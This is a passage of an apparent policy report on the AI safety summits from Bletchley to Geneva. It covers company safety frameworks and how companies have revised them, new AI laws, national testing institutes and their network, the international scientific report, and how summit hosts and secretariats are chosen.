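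In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the same twelve companies in more detail. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, because the thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Such thresholds fall short of the Seoul pledge, which requires that someone be able to assess whether a company has breached them. Most companies also use phrases like "may consider" for drastic steps such as pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

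These scores need careful interpretation, partly because the criteria come from a risk management proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also a co-author of the study and a critic of the Paris summit. Aviation has also had decades of accidents to learn from, so a young industry would score badly on this scale even if it was trying hard. Comparing the companies with each other is fairer. Stelling and colleagues found that a company matching the best score any company had achieved on each criterion would reach 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting what a competitor has already promised.

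### Do companies do what they promise?

A strict framework is of little use if the company ignores it, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it does. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, rated Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented" based on the company's own answer to a survey.

The evidence is better for an older pledge, the 2023 White House commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed them. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws. They searched what each company had itself published up to 31 December 2024 for evidence on each indicator. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed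 on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company scored 54% (53% in the longer version of the paper). OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Companies did worst on the commitment to secure model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The results section gives an average of 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual scores. Three companies met two of the three indicators and the other two can have met only one each, which makes eight points out of a possible 48.

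The study is also relevant to Seoul, where the signatories promised frameworks and affirmed a list of current best practices, from testing by outsiders to labelling AI-generated content. The list matches the eight White House commitments almost item by item. Nine of the 16 first signatories in Seoul had also signed the White House commitments, and these nine average 64% in the scores that Wang and colleagues report. The other seven companies in the study, including Nvidia, which joined the Seoul pledge later, average 37%. The hosts in Seoul had apparently gathered many of the companies that were already the most open about their practices.

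The study measures disclosure, however, so it cannot show whether a company kept its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could do everything it had promised and still score badly. This matters most for the security of model weights, where a careful company has good reason to disclose little. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had disclosed something on every security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

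Some scores are also too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that make no such models got the points automatically. The study cannot separate the effect of a pledge from what a company would have done anyway. For example, all 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they might have done without a pledge because it is good advertising. The evidence ends six weeks before the Paris deadline, so the scores do not show whether companies have followed the frameworks they published for it.

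### Promises that change afterwards

In Seoul the companies promised to publicly explain any change of approach, and outsiders can check this fairly well by comparing versions of their frameworks. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven companies. He counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, a threshold, a commitment's scope or how binding the commitment was.

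Three-quarters of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. Companies also added 173 new commitments. Zhu then checked whether each company's own account of the revision disclosed each change. For 64% of the changes, the account did not identify what had changed and in which direction, and for 30% it gave no hint of the change. Companies were more open about strengthening commitments than weakening them. They did not identify the change and its direction for 52% of strengthened commitments, compared with 70% of weakened ones.

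One of Google DeepMind's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, previously mentioned a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace. The new version compares the pace only with "historical rates", but the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which seems inconsistent with the pledge it signed in Seoul.

Claude models did much of the coding in this study, although Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies it examines. Zhu checked the disputed cases himself, but no other person coded the changes independently. The models' classifications differed most on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, so the 64% is less certain than the finding that most changes were weakenings. Zhu does not accuse anyone of concealment, since the staff who write a summary may be most enthusiastic about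 what they added.

The most important changes are to companies' pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these pledges by June 2026. Anthropic's February 2026 version turned some binding commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for drastic action on AI and that its reviewers include prominent advocates, but the changes are in the companies' own documents.

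Some of the companies give competition as the reason. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. The companies face the same racing game as governments, and the Seoul signatories had no means of checking on each other. The condition is a reasonable description of the problem but not a reasonable reading of paragraph IV, because the companies did not make that promise conditional on what their competitors did.

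### From pledge to law

Since Seoul, lawmakers in two places have passed laws that bear on safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks to society as a whole. The easiest way to show compliance is to sign a code of practice, which requires a company to keep a safety framework, review it at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code, and xAI has signed only its chapter on safety and security. Mistral has published no framework but, as a signatory, may have to show one to regulators. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

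California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework that sets out their thresholds for catastrophic risk. If they make a material change, they have thirty days to publish the new version and justify the change. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

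California and New York also require developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. California allows 15 days after discovery and New York 72 hours, but both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The signatories of the Seoul text affirmed only that they would "work toward information sharing".

The Seoul summit's contribution was to spread the frameworks that companies promised there, which are much the same document that these laws require. Anthropic had already introduced the first framework in September 2023, two months before Bletchley, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. Most companies published their frameworks in 2025 or earlier, before California's law took effect, and the largest group came out around the Paris deadline, six months before the EU's duties for these models began.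 Some of these companies were surely preparing for regulation, but no law yet obliged them to publish. By the time legislators had to decide what to require, about a dozen companies had shown that publishing a framework was feasible, which made it harder for the industry to call the duty impractical.

The laws probably explain more of what has happened since. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached. The three Chinese signatories, based outside both jurisdictions, still have none. This comparison is weak evidence at best, since Chinese companies are also subject to their own government's AI rules and may see less reason to please a foreign public.

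A legal duty does not guarantee a better promise, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to make the wording vaguer. Zhu found that companies failed to identify 60% of material changes in the three framework revisions before California's law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to say that the law made things worse.

Zhu thinks lawmakers should have required companies to list every material change to their frameworks, and whether it tightens or loosens their commitments, rather than asking them to justify the changes. A company can write a justification without listing the commitments it has loosened. Anthropic has come closest to what Zhu proposes. It has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which it loosened its promise to pause.

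### Newer pledges

At the New Delhi summit, India asked companies for commitments that were much easier to make. On 19 February 2026 its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which he called a "significant outcome" of the summit, according to Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes them as two voluntary commitments that leading frontier companies and Indian companies endorsed together.

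The companies agreed to improve understanding of how people use AI, so that governments can make better policy on jobs and other matters. They also agreed to evaluate their models in more languages and local contexts. Neither commitment involves holding back a model. Indian signatories included Sarvam and Soket, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026). Both commitments could help India, where a model tested mainly in English may fail many users. Companies that want Indian customers have commercial reasons to keep these commitments, so the lack of enforcement matters less than it did in Seoul.

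At the G7 meeting in Evian in June 2026, AI executives made governments an offer on standards. Critics objected that the offer lacked enforcement. This objection matters more for some standards than for others. Developers would follow a common format for testing models even with little enforcement, but they would be tempted to break a standard that delayed a profitable model. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous created the same temptation, and within about two years four of the largest signatories had loosened their own versions of that promise.

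## Creating bodies that outlast the meeting

When a summit ends, its organisers return to other work, and the next host may not follow up on what they started, as happened in Paris with the companies' safety frameworks. A host can avoid this by setting up a body that keeps working between meetings.

To become an institution, a body announced at a summit needs a mandate, a budget, staff and an owner. The mandate sets out what the body should produce and for whom. The budget has to come from someone who can release money, which few summit guests can do on the spot. The staff need to have this work as their job, and the owner is a minister or agency that has to answer for the body if it produces nothing. Governments can easily agree on a mandate at a summit because endorsing one doesn't require them to spend anything. The other three usually depend on funding from a treasury.

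Britain had most of its institute in place before the Bletchley summit. In spring 2023 it set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million. In November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, still led by Ian Hogarth, and the summit gave the institute an international audience. The United States announced its own institute the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which already had offices, scientists and a line in the federal budget.

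### A scientific report with a deadline

About 30 governments at Bletchley commissioned a review, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. After an interim version for the Seoul summit, 96 experts produced the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit opened. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, thirteen days before the New Delhi summit. The summits give the writers a deadline and ministers an occasion to read the report, though few ministers seem to have done so in Paris.

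A team of over 30 people drafted the second edition and sent early versions to specialists (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations then commented on the whole draft, as did senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers decided which comments to accept. Governments had no power to approve the text line by line, as they do with the summaries of the UN's climate panel. The report also makes no policy recommendations, which gives governments less to dispute.

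No government can veto the text, so one that dislikes it can only withhold its support. The United States backed the first edition, which experts had written mostly under Biden and which appeared nine days after Trump took office. It commented on drafts of the second but "declined to sign the final version", in the words of Bengio, quoted in Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). He called the refusal largely symbolic but would have preferred a wider consensus.

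It is unclear whether the US government objected to the report's content or was avoiding international cooperation in general. The blog Equitable Futures favours the general explanation that the government does not want any constraints, and cites its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. But the US government signed the New Delhi declaration less than three weeks later. That declaration names no risks, while the report is almost entirely about them, so the content probably mattered.

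The refusal did little damage to the report. All 28 countries at Bletchley except the United States nominated somebody to the 2026 panel, as did Mexico and New Zealand. Researchers at Stanford and MIT helped write the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers. China nominated a panel member, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, served as senior advisers. The refusal is more likely to matter in Washington, where officials who don't want to act on the report can say that the government never endorsed it.

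A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The team had started publishing shorter updates in October 2025 because it thought the field was moving too fast for one annual report, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

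Meanwhile the United Nations had created a scientific panel on AI, which published its first assessment in July 2026. To avoid overlap, Bengio's team narrowed the second edition to risks from the most capable systems and left out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, all of which the first edition had covered. The division is sensible, but it leaves the report with the subject that the hosts in Paris and New Delhi were least keen to discuss. India still adopted the report, and its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword tying safety to fair access to computing power and data.

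The report has many official sponsors, but in practice its main owner is the British government. Bengio and colleagues trace its mandate to the world leaders at Bletchley, whereas the British government commissioned it according to the press release for the second edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The second interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is numbered in the research series of Britain's technology department. Nine of the fourteen people in the report's secretariat work for Britain's AI institute and the other five for Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. If the British government lost interest, the other governments' support would not cover any salaries.

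### The British and American institutes

Britain's institute has now worked under three prime ministers. Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. The technology department (DSIT) announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, insisted that its work "won't change".

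The institute's funding suggests that the government was serious about it. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, reports that the institute received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, more than any other agency that tests advanced models. In July 2026 the next prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the technology department, and Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* reported that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Three months later the government promised another £120 million, nearly two years of the institute's current budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had by then caused security incidents during testing, which put pressure on governments to respond.

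The American institute has had a harder time. It started with $10 million, and when the Biden administration asked for more, Congress made cuts instead. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that others had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as "more or less the same". That was fair to its testing work, but the center also acquired a diplomatic task that few people at Bletchley had imagined for a safety institute, which was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

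In spring 2026 Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company did not release it to the public. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) describes Mythos as the apparent trigger for a change of White House policy in May, when the administration decided that the government should evaluate new models before release. The National Security Agency was reportedly also testing Mythos.

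This made CAISI's work more important and its independence harder to keep. Its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, had been in the job only days when the White House told him to resign in April. In June the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while officials carried out a new executive order on testing, and to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, attributes this account to people familiar with the matter, who added that CAISI was still evaluating models internally. OpenAI asked the government to give CAISI, which tests its models, more resources.

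The halt did not end publication permanently. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The order either was brief or did not cover foreign models.

The institute changed its name again in October 2026, to CAISSI, because the US government now says "super intelligence", or SI, for what others call AI. The same month, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to have three of CAISSI's senior officials work under Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISSI still helps test models before release, and NIST is collecting comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things.

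Britain and the United States can both still test advanced models, and Britain can do far more of it than in 2023. Britain has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to examine models before release. Other countries' institutes are much smaller. Canada has budgeted 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, Australia about 30 million Australian dollars over four, and Japan's institute has around 23 staff. The British and American testers depend on voluntary agreements with developers and have no right to inspect models. The EU's AI Office has more power, because European law lets it demand documents, run its own evaluations and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

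Other countries are likely to learn less from testing as security services become more involved in it. At Bletchley, the governments that met on the second day planned to share results with countries where a model would be deployed. As a civilian agency, CAISI could share its findings with the public and other researchers. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

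### A network of institutes

Testers in different countries can get different results from the same model, which is one reason for them to work together. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said companies had been slow to open their models to testing because many were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common procedures. He had an interest in making that excuse, but the lack of common procedures was a real problem.

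The leaders in Seoul agreed in May 2024 to link their institutes in a network, which began work that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy backed the plan but take part only through the EU. India announced its own institute in January 2025 but is not a member.

The network's first joint test shows what agreeing on procedures involves. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. According to Singapore AISI, the technical teams met every week and wrote down each choice, including how they phrased the questions and how much randomness they allowed in the answers. A model with randomness set to zero always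 picks its most likely next word, and it may get a different score if a tester allows more. The teams also ran the test on two software platforms to see whether the tools could work together.

Two larger exercises followed, both led by Singapore, Japan and Britain. One tested how well models keep to safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The other covered AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, and looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes its purpose as improving testing methods, not ranking models. The department does not list the United States among the participants in either exercise.

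The Americans stayed in the network anyway. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety institutes" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a change of focus to reflect long-term priorities. The name also made membership easier to defend in Washington, whether or not that was the reason for it.

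In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which advises independent testers on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to show its full abilities. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as a complement to guidance that NIST had already published. In the standards game, publishing first is how one side gets an agreement close to its own preference. CAISI's mission includes helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards, which it can pursue from inside the network. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, still calls the network one of the summits' most tangible policy innovations.

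The network has no power to stop a release, and its members have not tried to give it any. This has helped it last, because a government can share advice on running tests without accepting limits on its companies.

China is not a member of the testing network, and the American institute's mission includes evaluating the systems of "adversary" countries. It has assessed two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and did not need the developers' permission because the weights are public. These tests are a poor substitute for Chinese participation, because China's government has had no part in choosing the methods and could easily dismiss an unfavourable result as a rival's propaganda. The two main bodies that grew out of the early summits therefore each lack one of the two leading powers. China takes part in the scientific report, but the United States no longer endorses it, and the testing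 network includes the United States but not China.

Nearly all of these bodies have changed their names, which can make them hard to follow.

| Original name | Name in late 2026 | Main source of money or staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute | British government |
| US AI Safety Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | US government |
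| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Each member's own institute |
| International AI Safety Report | Unchanged | British government, with Mila in Canada |

### The projects from Paris and New Delhi

France wanted its summit to leave behind a body that would fund AI in the public interest, and nine countries founded one in Paris called Current AI. The French government, several foundations and companies including Google pledged an initial $400 million, and Current AI set a target of $2.5 billion over five years.

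Current AI's backers announced more money at the summit than Britain gave its institute in 2025. But Britain's money came from one treasury and went to an organisation that already had staff, while Current AI has to collect from several donors. Each can pay on its own schedule, attach its own conditions or wait for the others to go first. The sum that has reached projects is therefore a better measure of Current AI than the sum announced.

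The initiatives in the New Delhi declaration, such as one commons for useful applications and another for safety tools, are further from becoming institutions. They have a mandate but no budget. Analysts had expected few concrete commitments because of the summit's broad agenda and the vague promises made at earlier summits, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

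A shared collection of tools needs little, perhaps a website and a few editors to remove what is out of date. The summit series has no permanent secretariat to employ the editors, so India's own officials are the obvious candidates. The collection may well be useful if they take it on, but if every country waits for another to start, it will probably not be updated after 2026.

### Does it help to have one paymaster?

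The record so far suggests that a body lasts longer if one government funds it from its own budget. Britain's institute has grown, and the report, which depends heavily on British money and staff, has had two full editions and two updates. The network has a British coordinator and relies on institutes funded by their own governments. None of these had to wait for a group of donors to agree on how to split the cost.

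But ownership by a single government has protected these bodies' existence better than their purpose. A new government in Washington kept the American institute, then changed its mission, removed its head and for a time silenced it. British ministers also changed their institute's emphasis, but more gently, and its budget grew. Politics may explain the difference better than institutional form does. Starmer's and Burnham's governments wanted roughly what Sunak had wanted from the British institute, while Trump had campaigned against Biden's approach to AI.

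Usefulness at home better explains why both institutes survived. Ministers of any party want to know whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a bank. The Trump administration was suspicious of safety institutes until Mythos gave it a reason to want one. A shared collection of good practice helps many countries a little, so no finance minister is likely to fight for it. Britain's example is also weaker evidence that summits create lasting bodies, because its taskforce existed before the summit and would probably have carried on without one.

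Shared bodies can last for decades under the right terms. Finlay mentions the International Civil Aviation Organization, which governments established in 1944, and CERN, which has been running for seven decades. Both belong to many states and have outlived dozens of changes of government. But their treaties require members to contribute every year, so a new minister who wants to stop paying has to leave the organisation openly. An AI summit can't impose such an obligation. Its shared projects rely on each government choosing to pay again, and a government can stop without telling anyone.

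The scientific report is the most exposed to this weakness because it depends so heavily on Britain. Protecting it would cost little, since its secretariat is small and already split between two countries. Canada or a future host could pay more of the cost before Britain has any reason to withdraw.

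## Handing the summit to the next host

Most promises from an AI summit are due at the next one, which a different government hosts. The new host can drop them without breaking any rule, because the series has no charter, no membership and no permanent staff to remind it of them.

### The thresholds that disappeared

In May 2024 the ministers in Seoul hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready for the Paris summit. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions the work.

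Anyone could discover the loss by reading the texts side by side, and a careful reader of the leaked Paris draft could have complained in advance. But the comparison does not show why it happened. The governments may have drafted proposals and argued over them, or they may never have started, and the work had no chair whom an outsider could ask.

Other promises from the first two summits lasted longer. The scientific report had a chair and a paid staff, and it was easy to check whether each of the sixteen companies that promised a safety framework had one by the deadline. But 27 countries and the EU had promised the thresholds jointly, so no single official had to explain why there were none. The ministers had also worded their promise so cautiously that any of them could deny having broken it.

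A few weeks before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues warned in their Oxford memo that hosts who set their own agendas might neglect important work already under way, though they thought the flexible model had worked well so far. That model had hardly been tested, because Britain hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second. Paris was the first summit where the previous hosts were no longer in charge.

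### How Switzerland got the summit

There is no formal procedure for choosing a host. The best account of how hosts are chosen comes from two Swiss ministries, UVEK (which covers communications) and EDA (foreign affairs), whose internal drafts from 2025 became public under Switzerland's transparency law. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026) describes an informal "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts, in which the current host has a say in who comes next.

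The Swiss minister Albert Rösti had expressed interest at Bletchley. In Paris he proposed Geneva for 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*, but Narendra Modi announced at the same event that India would host the next summit. Switzerland then aimed for 2027 and sought India's support. Swiss officials had been in touch with the Indian organisers since December 2024. Switzerland co-chaired a working group for the New Delhi summit and planned a joint event with India at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The draft budget set aside 130,000 francs for the campaign, including 50,000 for a stand at the New Delhi exhibition.

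In December 2025 India had still sent Switzerland only "certain positive signals" about hosting the 2027 summit. Other countries wanted to host it too, so the Swiss sought support from other governments. A month later, the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) said that the final decision would come in New Delhi. In February, at a working session there with Modi and other leaders, President Guy Parmelin announced that Geneva would host the summit, Swissinfo reported.

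This procedure requires few resources, and it drew Switzerland into India's preparations a year before its own preparations began in earnest. But a candidate that needs the current host's goodwill has little reason to ask what became of earlier promises, and the losing candidates cannot know which criteria they failed to meet. Before the Paris summit, Dennis and colleagues had called for a more transparent process.

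### Four proposals from Oxford

Velasco and colleagues considered four ways to choose a host. In a fixed rotation, as in the G7, everyone knows the order years ahead, but a country's turn may come when it has neither the money nor the interest. In a bidding system like that of the UN climate conferences, candidates have to show that they have both, but rich countries have an advantage and the contest can cause bad feeling. Hosting could also rotate among regions, which spreads the opportunity but may give the summit to a region that is poorly prepared. Or two countries could host together, as Britain and South Korea did.

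One proposal would combine regional rotation with bidding. Countries from a core group of leading AI powers would bid when their region's turn came, and the group would choose the host two years in advance. The series already does some of this informally. Its hosts, from Britain to the United Arab Emirates, have alternated between Europe and Asia, with no turn yet for Africa or the Americas, and the UAE will have had about two years' notice. A vote would be harder to introduce because governments would first have to agree on who belongs to the core group.

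The memo also covers three kinds of secretariat, the office that handles a summit's logistics, documents and contacts. The simplest is the present one, in which the host does the work with a small team and perhaps some advice from the previous and next hosts. This is cheap and adaptable, but much of the knowledge leaves with the team. Another kind, an independent, permanent office, could follow up on promises between summits. Governments would have to agree on its funding and location, and some might trust it less because of where it was. The OECD, for example, hosts the Global Partnership on AI, but China is not an OECD member.

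Velasco and colleagues prefer a compromise in which a small permanent unit works alongside staff appointed by each host. Similar processes have usually created the institution before the meetings. Governments first agreed the UN climate convention, which established the secretariat that now organises the yearly conferences. The AI summits would have to add an institution to meetings that already exist, which governments might find harder to negotiate.

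The scientific report's secretariat of fourteen people has kept it going under four different hosts, which suggests that a small unit can be enough. A unit of that size could have sent France a list of unfinished business, including the thresholds, some months before the summit. It could not have forced France to discuss them, but France would have had to take them up, reject them or visibly ignore them.

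Velasco and colleagues propose setting the agenda on the model of the European Union, where three successive presidencies agree a common programme for 18 months. Three successive summit hosts would agree a shared agenda, so that participants would know what to expect and each host would still have room for its own priorities. However, a powerful country could dominate the trio, and a host might struggle to respond to new developments.

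This second problem is worse for AI summits than for the EU, where each presidency lasts six months, because three yearly summits span at least two years, a long time in AI. In December 2025 UVEK and EDA refused to settle Geneva's topics 18 months ahead because they thought it very likely that some would be out of date within months. That is a good reason not to fix topics early, but promises don't go out of date in the same way. A trio could let each host choose its own theme and jointly keep a list of what earlier summits had promised, with a name beside each item.

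The fourth proposal is to hold a meeting between the annual summits. Ministers and technical experts from the core group would review progress on past commitments, discuss the latest science and prepare the next summit. Such a meeting in the autumn of 2024 might have revealed that nobody was working on the thresholds. But these meetings would add to the cost and planning, and governments outside the core group could arrive at the summit to find the important decisions already made.

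The case for an interim meeting has grown stronger since January 2025, when Velasco and colleagues described summits taking place about every six months and worried that this was too often. The gaps have since lengthened, from nearly seven months between Bletchley and Seoul to nearly nine between Seoul and Paris and twelve between Paris and New Delhi. Geneva will follow New Delhi sixteen months later.

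### Would rules drive leaders away?

The main objection to the proposals, which Velasco and colleagues raise themselves, is that hosts may lose interest in a summit they cannot shape freely. A president's involvement makes the event more prestigious, and the sherpas can use the publicity to press other governments for commitments. If the president is not involved, other leaders may send deputies, and the sherpas would have less to bargain with. Velasco and colleagues admit, however, that the early summits may have succeeded because leaders in Britain and France were unusually determined, in which case the loose format deserves less of the credit.

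Other summits suggest that the danger is limited. Leaders still come to the G7, which has a fixed order of hosts, and to the G20 and APEC, which have rules on attendance. But those rules leave each host a good deal of freedom over its themes, so they offer little reassurance about a shared agenda, the proposal most likely to annoy a president. A secretariat that keeps a record of promises would limit the host much less.

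Switzerland has made the question less pressing for 2027 by preferring ministers to heads of government, mostly for financial reasons. UVEK and EDA calculated that heads of government would add several million francs in security and protocol costs, and expected them to bring Switzerland less extra publicity than they would bring a large country with a powerful president. The Seoul summit shows that ministers can agree on something specific. But Seoul attracted far less attention than Bletchley or Paris, as the Swiss officials also noted, and governments can more easily drop a promise that few people have heard of.

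### What governments have adopted

The Oxford memo allowed six months to name the next three hosts and start building a secretariat. Governments took thirteen months to name the hosts, and the secretariat was still ad hoc in July 2026.

| | Recommended in January 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Core countries bid, regions take turns, choice two years ahead | Hosts known up to 2028; no vote or published criteria |
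| Secretariat | Small permanent unit beside the host's staff | Each host sets up its own |
| Agenda | Three successive hosts plan together | Each host sets its own, with informal contact among the three |
| Meetings | Annual summit and an interim meeting | Sixteen months between summits; interim meetings still a proposal |

In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues argue that these informal arrangements limit the series' long-term effect on policy, and they call again for a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings. Governments understandably began by choosing hosts. Naming one requires nothing from the other countries and gives the chosen country some prestige, while a secretariat needs money from several treasuries and takes some control away from every future host.

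### Preparing for Geneva

Rösti has made continuity one of Switzerland's aims. When he announced the summit's dates in July 2026, he said the country wanted to establish stable and effective processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV (2026). But in September he told a business audience that the main goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI, as reported in Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

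The summit will take place at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre, back to back with AI for Good, the annual event of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. AI for Good attracts more than 5,000 people, so many of the summit's guests will already be in the city, which helps explain its modest budget of about six million francs. The Swiss communications and foreign ministries (UVEK and EDA) estimate that Britain spent around 43 million francs on Bletchley and France about 11 million on Paris, which seems to leave out security.

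According to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published by the Swiss communications office BAKOM, the government has deliberately kept its two priorities, the benefits of AI and its trustworthy use, open so that the summit can respond to new developments. The preliminary "Road to Geneva" events are open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Gianotti, who coordinates the preparations, was the first person to lead CERN for two full terms.

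The ministries' draft budget of December 2025 has much less for continuity. It allots 85,000 of about 4.9 million francs before reserves to five working groups on the summit's content, and 155,000 to an evening reception for ordinary visitors. These figures exaggerate the imbalance, because the salaries of the officials doing the preparation come out of other budgets. The lack of any line for work after the summit is more worrying. The estimate has since risen, and the details may have changed.

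Sponsors are covering part of the cost. The draft terms offered companies that paid at least 250,000 francs a place on a panel in the official programme and two seats at a VIP dinner. In August the Swiss Federal Council said that sponsorship would not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. A panel seat does not give a company control of the agenda, but the assurance would be more convincing if the organisers published which speakers' employers had paid.

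### What the consultation can and cannot support

In April 2026, GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace ran a consultation that drew on 55 written submissions and an invitation-only roundtable of 42 people. Contributors were frustrated with summits that produce principles and no implementation. They wanted practical results, such as audit templates and training materials, and a mechanism for following up on those results, set up before the summit began.

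The organisers say that this was not a representative survey. The people involved mostly worked in Switzerland, and many came from technology companies, universities and consultancies that could benefit from the tools they proposed. Two officials from the departments preparing the summit helped moderate the roundtable. The report stresses how closely the roundtable and the submissions agreed, but this is less impressive than it looks because at least eight people took part in both, including employees of Amazon's cloud business and the chipmaker Nvidia.

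The report's advice on the agenda is also hard to follow. It urges the Swiss to limit themselves to a few workstreams and names five, then adds investment incentives and the future of knowledge work, and ends with fifteen recommendations. Its call for a follow-up mechanism is more persuasive, because the missing thresholds are reason enough for one, however many people made the call.

### The Emirati co-chair

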